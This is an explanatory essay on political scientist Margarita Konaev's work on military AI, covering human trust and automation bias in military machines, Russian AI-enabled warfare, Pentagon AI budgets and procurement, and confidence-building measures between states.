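# Margarita Konaev on military AI adoption, Russian autonomy and trust in AI

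## Who Margarita Konaev is and what she has argued

Margarita (Rita) Konaev is a political scientist who studies how armed forces, chiefly those of the United States and Russia, adopt artificial intelligence. She came to the subject from research on war, especially urban warfare. Her work therefore focuses less on how machines perform in tests than on whether soldiers will use them sensibly and whether armies can change quickly enough to benefit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published much of this work, and she wrote most of her longer studies with co-authors.

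Konaev has a bachelor's degree from Brandeis University, a master's in conflict resolution from Georgetown and a doctorate in political science from the University of Notre Dame. She held postdoctoral fellowships at the University of Pennsylvania and the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, and was a non-resident fellow of the Modern War Institute at West Point. She also published on armed conflict and urban warfare in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia. Before joining CSET, she worked in marketing and communications at Gartner, a business research firm. She was a research fellow at CSET by July 2019 and later also became its deputy director of analysis. By August 2026, CSET's page *Margarita Konaev* listed her among its alumni. She has also been a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, according to its page *Margarita Konaev*. The page *Margarita "Rita" Konaev* from the Center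 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists her as an adjunct senior fellow there.

### Automated, autonomous and learning machines

By 2020, the US Department of Defense had been using AI of some kind for more than 40 years, in autopilots, missile guidance and missile defence, while people set the tasks and authorised lethal force. Machine learning then widened the range of jobs that machines could share with people.

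Writers on the subject use its basic terms loosely, and official definitions conflict. In October 2020 Konaev published a two-part study with Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky. The budgetary half, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), uses a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. An automated system performs scripted tasks by following fixed rules without deviation. An autonomous system pursues a goal in unscripted conditions with little or no human supervision, composing several courses of action and selecting one. For example, an autopilot that holds a set altitude is automated, while a truck that plans its own way around a blocked road is performing an autonomous function. Konaev and colleagues add that no system is truly autonomous, so the word fits particular functions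 better than whole machines.

A machine-learning system finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, without a programmer writing the rules. "Machine learning" describes how a system acquired its behaviour, while "automated" and "autonomous" describe how much freedom it has to act. A learning system may steer a vehicle or only sort surveillance images. Such systems pose particular difficulties for the people who work with them because their reasoning is often opaque, and some keep changing after they enter service, so a soldier's experience with one can become outdated.

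An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. Chatham House (2021) noted in a chapter on Russian military AI that all of Russia's uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, apart from experimental prototypes, were then remotely operated.

These distinctions are even less clear for weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whereas semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected. But one weapon may have several modes. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in the strategic half of *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, give the example of Aegis, a naval air-defence system that crews can switch between levels of autonomy. They count at least 50 weapon systems worldwide that could already engage targets without direct human involvement.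 Most protected ships, vehicles or bases from incoming projectiles when people would react too slowly.

### Human-machine teams

In a human-machine team, people share a task with machines and treat them as partners, not only as tools. The Pentagon wants such teams to keep a check on machine autonomy and to use people for what they do better than machines, such as judging context and solving unfamiliar problems. The machine can be a robot, a virtual assistant, or software embedded so deeply in another system that the user never sees it.

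Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, open with two American examples, one of which is the supply convoy. The US Army wanted to put fewer soldiers on the road in combat zones, but fully autonomous trucks did not yet exist, so planners considered having soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than existing practice.

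The estimate concerns exposure to danger, but the arrangement leaves the remaining soldiers with more watching and deciding to do and fewer comrades to help. They also have to know what the trucks behind them will do. A driver needs to be able to ask what the system would do on meeting an obstacle and get an answer in ordinary language. Konaev and colleagues point out that engineers have to design the system from the start to give such answers.

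The other example is Skyborg, a US Air Force programme for cheap autonomous drones that would fly with crewed fighter jets. A conventional fighter carries its sensors, weapons and pilot in one airframe, so finding the enemy means bringing the pilot close. Drones could carry sensors ahead while the crewed aircraft stayed back, and the Air Force could accept losing some drones to protect the rest of the formation. Like the convoy, this was still a projection when *Trusted Partners* appeared. *Trusted Partners* judged that the intelligent systems of the day were still largely tools and not true teammates.

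### Three claims

Konaev's best-developed claim is that armed forces need well-calibrated trust in their machines, not simply more of it. By trust she means a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned task. Trust calibration is how well that confidence matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. When soldiers trust a capable system too little, they don't use it, which researchers call a trust gap. The opposite error is automation bias, in which people trust a system so much that they miss its failures or follow its wrong advice. The experiments and accidents behind this claim show both errors, sometimes among experienced professionals.

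Defence researchers mostly tried to increase trust by making machines more transparent, reliable or robust. Konaev and colleagues accept that such features are necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the operator's age, training and state of mind, and on the habits of the organisation. The confidence one crew gains in a system under predictable conditions may not carry over to another crew or another battlefield. They therefore want more research on the people who use these systems, and more of it under operational conditions instead of in laboratories.

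This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves commanders with a problem, because trust is hard to measure. Researchers have tried using brain activity, facial expressions, questionnaires and people's willingness to take a machine's advice, but Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled measure. Without one, an army may discover that its trust was badly matched only when something goes wrong.

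In *Russian AI-Enabled Combat*, Konaev and Bendett (2019) conclude that Russia is unlikely to lead the world in AI but that its adversaries should not dismiss it. Samuel Bendett, Konaev's co-author, studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA. The reasons for doubt include low research spending, a small private AI sector, trouble keeping talented people and dependence on foreign chip equipment, according to Chatham House. The reason not to dismiss Russia is how it could use AI. Konaev and Bendett expected AI to strengthen things that Russia already did in war, such as jamming communications, spreading disinformation and directing artillery with drones, none of which requires the best laboratories.

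"Should not be dismissed" is a modest claim and hard to prove wrong. The forecast that accompanies it is firmer and has held so far. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes Russia adapting freely downloadable models from developers in the United States, China and Europe for military use, rather than trying to build frontier models where its own AI is weak. That is close to what one would expect if both parts of the 2019 judgement were sound.

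The third claim is that how an army adapts matters as much as what technology it owns. Konaev has developed it mainly in commentary on Ukraine, much of it with Owen J. Daniels. CNAS lists their articles *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia* and *The Russians Are Getting Better*, whose titles alone suggest that an early lead in adaptation need not last. The idea also appears in her earlier work on the Pentagon. In 2020, Konaev and colleagues predicted that many American projects in autonomy and AI would never reach fruition, and that others would fail to scale up or would be little used once in service. They gave organisational and budgetary reasons as well as technical ones. Counts of programmes and spending, which Konaev has also produced, are therefore an uncertain guide to military strength.

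### The dangers she writes about

In her studies for CSET, Konaev assumes that the United States should field military AI, and she treats accidents partly as obstacles to doing so. She is most concerned that people will misuse it. Konaev and colleagues argued that the short-term risks had less to do with AI replacing humans than with systems that fail to deliver and troops who lack the experience to use them properly. Commanders might also adopt a system too eagerly, before it could handle the conditions in which they used it.

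Friendly fire is the clearest example. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. Other failures come from brittleness, which means that a system performs well in the conditions it was trained for and badly outside them. *Trusted Partners* cites the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but it coped poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing outside a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. An enemy can also cause failures by corrupting the training data or deceiving the finished system. In one well-known demonstration, researchers got an algorithm to classify a turtle as a gun by changing pixels in the picture too slightly for a human to notice.

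Such errors may harm civilians. Konaev and her co-authors think more precise targeting could reduce civilian deaths, but they also warn that opaque systems may behave unpredictably in uncontrolled surroundings.

Speed also creates a risk of unintended war. Konaev and colleagues describe a RAND wargame in which the players for the United States and Japan linked their air defences and made them fully autonomous to signal resolve to China. North Korea then unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan. The system engaged the missile and fired back at North Korea, escalating the crisis. The study recommended that Washington maintain crisis communications with China and Russia and seek ways to cooperate with them on AI safety.

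### The report on confidence-building measures

Konaev returned to that problem in August 2023, when she and 22 others co-wrote a report that grew out of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) does not say who wrote which part, so its proposals are the group's and not hers in particular. Confidence-building measures, which became common in the Cold War, are steps, usually voluntary, that rivals take to make their behaviour more predictable to each other. They concern trust between governments rather than a soldier's trust in a machine.

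Both can be present in a single incident, however. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship judged correctly that it was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis identification over his own judgement and did not share his view. When people and machines both contribute to a decision, outsiders may struggle to tell whether an attack was intended.

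The report deals with foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. It proposes six measures:

- Crisis hotlines would let governments ask who or what had caused an incident. They depend on somebody answering: in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary.
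- Incident sharing would pool reports of accidents and near misses, as aviation does. The participants left open what should count as an incident and why anyone would report honestly.
- Model, transparency and system cards are documents that set out a system's intended uses, limits and test results. Outsiders find them hard to verify, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.
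- Content provenance and watermarking attach a record or a hidden mark of origin to AI-made material, which could help when a forged video circulates in a crisis. Determined users can remove watermarks or add them to authentic material.
- Collaborative red teaming has several parties probe a model together for dangerous abilities; in table-top exercises they talk through a simulated emergency. Where trust is low, even a simulation can be difficult to arrange.
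- Dataset and evaluation sharing would let laboratories exchange tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, for example about chemical or biological weapons. Export law restricts some of the information, and refusals cover only the dangers that people have already found.

None of these measures limits a weapon, which makes them easier to accept but also less consequential. Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what would persuade states to take part. Access to shared data might attract some countries, but it would be of little use to the United States or China, which have plenty of their own.

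## What experiments and accidents show about trust in military machines

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev's fullest treatment of trust, she and her colleagues reviewed work by psychologists, engineers and military laboratories, along with an accident, and asked what the Pentagon should conclude. They included no experiment of their own, so their argument depends on other people's studies, some stronger than others.

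Their definition of trust covers a system's conclusions as well as its actions, so it applies both to a robot that carries ammunition and to software that ranks targets. Citing a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, they treat trust as an operator's perception of a system's behaviour rather than a trait of the system. Two operators can trust the same machine to different degrees, so an army needs to know why they differ.

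### Where trust comes from

Konaev and colleagues divide the influences on trust into dispositional, situational and learned ones. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, personality and culture. In a 2018 Ipsos survey of 18,000 adults, younger people trusted AI more than older people, and 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted it, compared with 25 percent of Americans. If people trust AI less as they age, junior soldiers may trust it more than their commanders do. Differences between countries could also cause problems in NATO operations. But the survey is weak evidence for either concern. Konaev and colleagues note that some respondents may have been thinking of Siri and others of the Terminator, and that an earlier study of attitudes to robots found Americans the most positive.

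Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. People under stress, or doing several things at once, tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations even when other signs contradict them. Learned trust comes from experience and training, but more of either does not always improve it. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who are used to reliable automation are worse at noticing malfunctions when the automation is in control than when they are in control themselves. Training can teach people how often a system normally errs, but it can also make them so used to the system that they stop checking it.

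Different measures of trust, from brain activity to questionnaires, may produce different results. Counting how often people take a machine's advice can mismeasure trust, because a soldier may follow advice he doubts when he has no time to check it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet researchers test them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and seeing how much people rely on it.

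### Too little trust and too much

To see what calibration requires, suppose that a sensor system gives 100 alerts in clear weather, 90 of them correct, and 100 alerts in dust, 60 of them correct. One operator accepts every alert and another rejects every alert.

| Invented example | Operator who accepts every alert | Operator who rejects every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, 90 of 100 right | Acts on 10 false alerts | Ignores 90 real threats |
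| Dust, 60 of 100 right | Acts on 40 false alerts | Ignores 60 real threats |

If both mistakes are equally bad, accepting every alert is the better policy in either weather. But acting on a false alert may mean shooting at a friendly aircraft. Suppose the commander considers that three times as bad as ignoring a real threat. In clear weather, accepting every alert then incurs 30 penalty points, compared with 90 for ignoring every alert. In dust, it incurs 120, compared with 60. The better policy now depends on the weather, but neither operator adjusts to it. Telling them that the system is right 75 percent of the time on average would not help much, because that figure is too low for clear weather and too high for dust. A well-calibrated operator would know the difference and, given time, would check the alerts that came in dust.

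An operator who rejects everything a system recommends has a trust gap. Konaev and colleagues cite research in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and preferred human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. People often start with high expectations of software, then lose too much trust in it after an early mistake. Some researchers would restore trust through training or a more transparent system, while others argue that a system must be useful enough for people to forgive its failures. Military operators may not have that choice, because safety procedures determine whether a faulty system returns to use.

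In the Squad X programme, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, had ground and air robots scout ahead of infantry in desert and mock city blocks. Software combined what the robots found and sent it to the soldiers' handheld devices. If soldiers ignore the devices because they don't trust them, the robots add little. One lesson from the early 2019 trials, according to a shorter version of the argument listed by CSET, was to include the AI in planning and rehearsal, so that soldiers could work out before the mission how far to trust it.

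An operator who accepts all of a machine's output shows automation bias. This can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong warning or instruction.

### Pilots, students and a robotic mule

*Trusted Partners* cites a flight simulator study of 25 pilots. The researchers tested for errors of commission by giving the pilots an automated warning of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal. All of the pilots shut down the engine. The researchers tested for errors of omission by having the automation fail without warning, for example by loading the wrong altitude clearance or radio frequency. The pilots missed 55 percent of these failures, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect them.

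The 100 percent figure is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747, which can keep flying after losing an engine, so shutting one down was a reasonable precaution against a fire. A single-engine fighter would have been a harder test. However, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had acted against the rule they described, which is better evidence of automation bias than the shutdowns alone.

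Konaev and colleagues credit the pilot figures to a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, but the figures probably come from *Automation Bias*, a related study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The 1999 paper seems to be about an experiment with students, which Skitka described for NASA in *Automation*.

That experiment had a comparison group without automation. Eighty undergraduates steered a symbol, reported waypoints and watched gauges in a simplified flight task with 100 events. Half had an automated aid that was right 94 percent of the time, and they knew that it could err and that the gauges could not. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with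 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so taking the aid away would have removed the bias but made the results worse.

Skitka also asked the students how reliable the aid was. They estimated about 82 percent, well below the true figure, even though their behaviour showed that they trusted it too much. An army that relied on questionnaires to check whether its soldiers trusted a machine too much or too little could draw the wrong conclusion.

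In a Pentagon programme, participants worked in a simulation with an "autonomous squad member", a robotic mule that accompanied soldiers on foot. The researchers varied what the robot displayed, such as its current goal, its priority and the extra fuel it expected to use. Participants understood the robot best when it showed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome. Adding information about uncertainty did not increase their trust further. Konaev and colleagues contrast this with other studies, in which people found machines more trustworthy when the machines gave estimates of uncertainty, and the human-machine team sometimes performed better. They suggest that the value of such information depends on the mission and the person.

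A related experiment tested what happened when the mule made mistakes. Participants trusted it less, and displaying its reasoning did not restore their trust. This matters for designers who hope that a good explanation will make up for a poor machine. But people should trust a machine less after it errs, so the drop alone does not show whether their trust fell too far.

### The Patriot shooting-down

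On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s returning from a mission over Baghdad approached Patriot missile batteries in central Iraq. The Patriot system misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile and raised an alert. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, readying the launchers made it fire. A few seconds later it destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. A Patriot had earlier hit a British Tornado.

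Konaev and colleagues find all three sources of trust in the accident. Patriot operators were relatively young and junior, which may have disposed them to trust the machine. They had learned to rely on it in exercises that gave them too little practice telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles, and the culture of their air defence branch encouraged over-trust. The situation added pressure because the crews were protecting advancing troops against a feared Iraqi chemical attack. These influences reinforced one another. A crew with more varied training might have questioned the alert even under stress, and a poorly trained crew might have had time to compensate if it had been under less pressure.

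This is a plausible reading, though one accident cannot show how much each factor mattered. John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory concluded that the crews did what they had been trained to do. If so, an operator who doubted the machine would also have had to go against their training. In automatic mode, an order to prepare also had the effect of an order to fire, which was a fault of design and procedure as much as of trust.

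The same accident can also support opposite lessons. The 2023 report on confidence-building measures, which Konaev co-wrote, presents the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 as a case in which an officer trusted the Aegis system over his own correct judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. Such cases show that misplaced trust can cause deaths, but they are a poor guide to whether too much trust or too little is more common.

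### Why built-in trust is not enough

Konaev and colleagues accept that engineers need to build explanations, auditable records and reliability into a machine, since people can hardly judge one whose behaviour they cannot predict or understand. But this involves trade-offs. Simple methods such as decision trees can be understood without a separate explanation but have generally been less accurate than deep learning, and a display of all a system's inner workings may be too complicated to use in combat.

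They call it insufficient because trust also depends on the operator, whom designers cannot control. In an Army Research Laboratory study of automated driving, researchers sorted soldiers into four groups by demographics, personality, responses to uncertainty and first impressions of the automation. The groups' facial expressions showed different reactions to the same technology, and the researchers concluded that some people might not need the display changes that helped others. Units also differ, in that some may accept an algorithm's conclusion without question, while others follow their own intuition or refer the matter to a superior. Trust earned with one crew may therefore not carry over to the next.

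In a study of simulated reconnaissance missions, a robot's explanations had no significant effect on people's trust when the robot was highly capable. Together with the mule experiments, this suggests that reliability matters more than explanation, and it weakens the claim that explanation is always necessary. It does not show that engineering is sufficient, because the participants were still particular people in a controlled setting. Explanations probably matter most when reliability varies, though this is partly a guess. In the invented example, an operator could manage without them in clear weather but would want to know when dust was impairing the sensor. Konaev and colleagues treat the relation between reliability and explanation as unsettled and ask for more research on it.

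Machines that keep learning pose a harder problem. The philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks argue that trust grows through repeated dealings, in which each side learns what the other values and how it will behave. A weapon that adapts to its surroundings disrupts that process because it may change in ways its operators do not expect. They call the battlefield "a dangerous place" to work out such a weapon's preferences. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental, but it identifies a real conflict between building trust and the Pentagon's desire for machines that adapt. Commanders could fix a system's behaviour during a mission and update it afterwards, though each large update would require some retraining.

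It is less clear that soldiers would respond with distrust. *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, Konaev's chapter on science fiction and human-machine teams, contrasts Roff and Danks's view with evidence that people become more likely to accept a machine's solution without question as its reasoning becomes harder to untangle. Konaev also draws from the fiction the idea that humans trust intelligent machines only while humans remain in control, a hypothesis that novels and films cannot test. If the evidence on opaque machines is right, soldiers may keep trusting an adaptive weapon after they stop understanding it, which would be worse than the refusal that Roff and Danks expect.

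Konaev and colleagues could not settle this because most of their evidence concerned older automation that followed fixed rules, and most of it came from laboratories. Few of the Pentagon's research programmes even mentioned trust. Their research agenda begins with studies under operational conditions and joint work with allies. They also want to know:

- whether explaining a decision calibrates trust better than opening the data and model to inspection;
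- which kinds of uncertainty a machine should report, and how;
- how trust changes when fewer soldiers do more of the watching and deciding;
- how reliable a system must be before an army fields it.

### Experiments since *Trusted Partners*

Later experiments support the view that both errors occur and that people and circumstances affect which one prevails. They also show more reluctance to use AI than the pilot and Patriot cases would suggest.

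The closest test of automation bias is by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

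In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also responded to evidence of the adviser's quality roughly as well-calibrated people should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

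Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, which Kahn and colleagues put at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the comparison contains 516. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They also cannot show that West Point's training caused the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, although they think it likely.

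Israeli evidence points more directly towards distrust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on one study.

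Explanation did matter here, so this result fits Konaev's view that transparency is necessary better than the reconnaissance study does. But being willing to approve a strike is not the same as judging well, and hesitating over one that could kill many civilians may be sensible. People may also behave differently in a survey than in a war. According to early press accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated potential targets in Gaza, had only seconds to judge each target. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If that is right, the important decision about trust was made before operators used the system, as was partly true of the Patriot.

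Senior officers' attitudes also depend on more than a system's performance. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, showing them imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from zero to one, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when its purpose was not lethal and when international rules governed it. The effect of international rules supports Konaev's claim that engineering alone does not produce trust, although the survey recorded what officers said about imaginary systems, not what they would do with real ones.

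Civilian research has found similar results. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and that it misled them on 1.7 percent. The paper also cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, with large differences between settings.

None of these military experiments measured errors of omission, which the pilots made 55 percent of the time. Nor did any take place under operational conditions, which Konaev and colleagues had put first on their agenda. The lack of evidence on workload matters especially because people make more automation-bias errors when they are busy. Shereshevsky's illustration is an AI system that produces fifty targets a day where a human-led process might have found a hundred in a year. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that typically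 took 12 minutes, so their results are weak evidence about officers who must review dozens of targets a day for months.

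## What budgets, research papers and investments show about military AI

Konaev and her colleagues cited a count of words in budget documents to support their complaint that the Pentagon was neglecting research on trust. At CSET, she often counted what governments, scientists and investors had put on record. Such counts cover hundreds of projects at once, but they provide little evidence of whether soldiers ended up using anything, and each leaves out something different.

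### The Pentagon's research budget

For the budgetary half of *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev and colleagues examined the documents the armed services and DARPA used to justify their fiscal 2020 research budgets to Congress. The study covered basic, applied and advanced research, but not later development or the purchase of finished systems. The documents divide the money into program elements, then projects, then smaller lines of work that the study calls components. The researchers searched the descriptions for two lists of keywords. The autonomy list included "robot" and "swarm" but also "algorithm" and "predictive", while the AI list included "machine learning" and "speech recognition". Of 2,312 components, they classed 789 as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI, with 198 in both groups.

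Only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2.3 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (3.8 percent) mention the word "trust". Konaev and colleagues considered this a serious gap because both too little and too much trust can do harm.

In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev and colleagues note that other descriptions contain related words such as "reliability", "robustness" and "explainability", which bear on trust but do not mean the same thing. The budget study does not count them, because words like "robust" and "security" are so common in military writing that a search would return many false matches. Instead, the researchers read the descriptions and judged that most mentioned no safety or security features. Specialists they consulted, some of them inside the Pentagon, largely agreed.

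The percentages probably exaggerate the neglect for another reason. Keywords such as "algorithm" and "automatic" pick up work in which no soldier deals with the machine, and a description of that work would have little reason to mention trust. It would be fairer to count only components about human-machine teams, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them. A word count also doesn't distinguish serious research from a passing mention. One Air Force project set out to measure and calibrate airmen's trust in autonomous systems, which is close to what Konaev wanted, but it counts the same as a description that uses the word once in a list.

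The amount of money was harder still to establish. Konaev and colleagues calculated it in three ways, and adding up their figures for the services and DARPA gives these totals for fiscal 2018 to 2020:

| Method | What it counts | AI | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Components whose own descriptions match | $5.9 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Program element | The whole cost of every program element whose description matches | $5.9 billion | $14.3 billion |
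| Maximum | Matching program elements, plus matching projects and components found elsewhere | $11.6 billion | $23.4 billion |

The first two methods agree closely on the AI total, but partly by luck, because they disagree about where the money went. For example, the Air Force planned to spend $1.15 billion on its University Research Initiatives between fiscal 2018 and 2024. The second method counts all of this as AI spending because the program element's description mentions AI among many other subjects, while the first counts none of it because none of the element's six components contains an AI keyword.

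Konaev and colleagues advised readers to treat the Pentagon's AI budget figures as a better guide to priorities than to spending. More than two-thirds of the AI money was also for autonomy, much of it probably for uncrewed vehicles, which left relatively little for uses such as cyber defence. Spending on basic AI research was smaller than it first appeared, because about 80 percent of that money was in three broad programmes that also paid for unrelated science. The researchers asked the Pentagon to publish clearer figures so that Congress could oversee the spending.

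### What the American and Chinese militaries bought

A signed contract is better evidence of adoption than a research plan. *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*, by Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues, compares purchasing records that the two militaries published between April and November 2020. CSET released the study in August 2023, almost three years later. The records contained 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts, and the researchers could assign most of them to seven uses, such as surveillance, maintenance and automatic target recognition.

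The two militaries had similar priorities, particularly intelligent and autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though the researchers warned that their method might have missed it. Both bought from a wide range of mostly small suppliers. The 300 American contracts went to 249 vendors, only eight of which won three or more, and the 119 Chinese contracts went to 102 vendors. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones.

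The contract counts do not show that the United States was buying two and a half times as much AI as China. The two countries organise military purchasing very differently, and the pandemic was disrupting it in both. A small software licence and a large vehicle programme also each count as one contract.

The finding about suppliers may partly reflect the short period, since few firms have time to win a second contract in eight months. CSET's later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 1,560 winning organisations in 2,857 Chinese award notices from 2023 and 2024. Each winner had about 1.8 notices on average, compared with 1.2 contracts per vendor in the 2020 data. State-owned firms and research institutes with defence ties still led, so established suppliers can keep their lead even when many small firms also win contracts.

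Researchers have also used purchase requests, which show what an army would like to try. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, recent Chinese requests cover uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfake disinformation. The range is broader than the 2020 contracts suggested, but a request is weaker evidence than a contract, and neither shows that a unit can use the product.

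US public records may now miss some of the most important deals. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Someone who repeated the 2020 comparison using only published notices could count hundreds of small contracts and learn little about the most important models.

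### Advice to the Pentagon, and what followed

By 2022 the Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects under way, but most of those meant for combat were still in development. In *Eye to eye in AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Konaev (2022) blamed bureaucracy, purchasing rules that suited ships and tanks better than software, and a culture that avoided risk. They made three main recommendations.

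Nurkin and Konaev's first recommendation was to put safe, secure and responsible AI ahead of speed. They thought rushing unreliable systems into service just to outdo China would be counterproductive. They cited a 2021 test in which targeting software was right about 25 percent of the time when interpreting data from different angles, although it estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. They wanted the Pentagon to test systems in more varied conditions, protect them against corrupted data, and require bidders to show how their products met its ethical principles. They also wanted it to develop trustworthy AI with allies.

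Nurkin and Konaev also wanted the Pentagon and industry to agree on what AI was for. In an IBM survey of 250 technology leaders at defence organisations, only about a third saw significant potential for AI in military logistics, one of the Pentagon's top priorities. Nurkin and Konaev suggested that the Pentagon explain its needs more clearly and train its buyers to use faster kinds of contract.

The third recommendation concerned nontraditional vendors, meaning start-ups and commercial technology firms outside the established defence industry. Many could get money for a prototype but ran out of time before the Pentagon could budget for production, a gap known as the "valley of death". Since the military would mostly add AI to existing equipment, these firms also had to work with the large contractors that maintained it. Start-ups complained that the contractors resisted them, but had a reputation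 themselves for not understanding military purchasing. Nurkin and Konaev wanted the Pentagon to bring the two groups together and settle the smaller firms' worries about losing their intellectual property.

Accrete AI, an AI company, paid for the report. Its chief executive and its federal chief technology officer advised the authors, and the technology officer also reviewed drafts. AI companies stood to gain from much of what the report proposed. That does not make the advice wrong, and the complaint about slow purchasing was common at the time.

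The Pentagon has since brought in commercial developers, though not quite as the report described. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help build AI into national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). These firms are nontraditional vendors, but they are rich enough to survive a slow budget cycle, so their selection is weak evidence that small companies can now cross the valley of death more easily.

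A dispute with Anthropic then exposed a problem that the 2022 recommendations had not covered. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this chronology from a later court opinion. Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon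 within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic.

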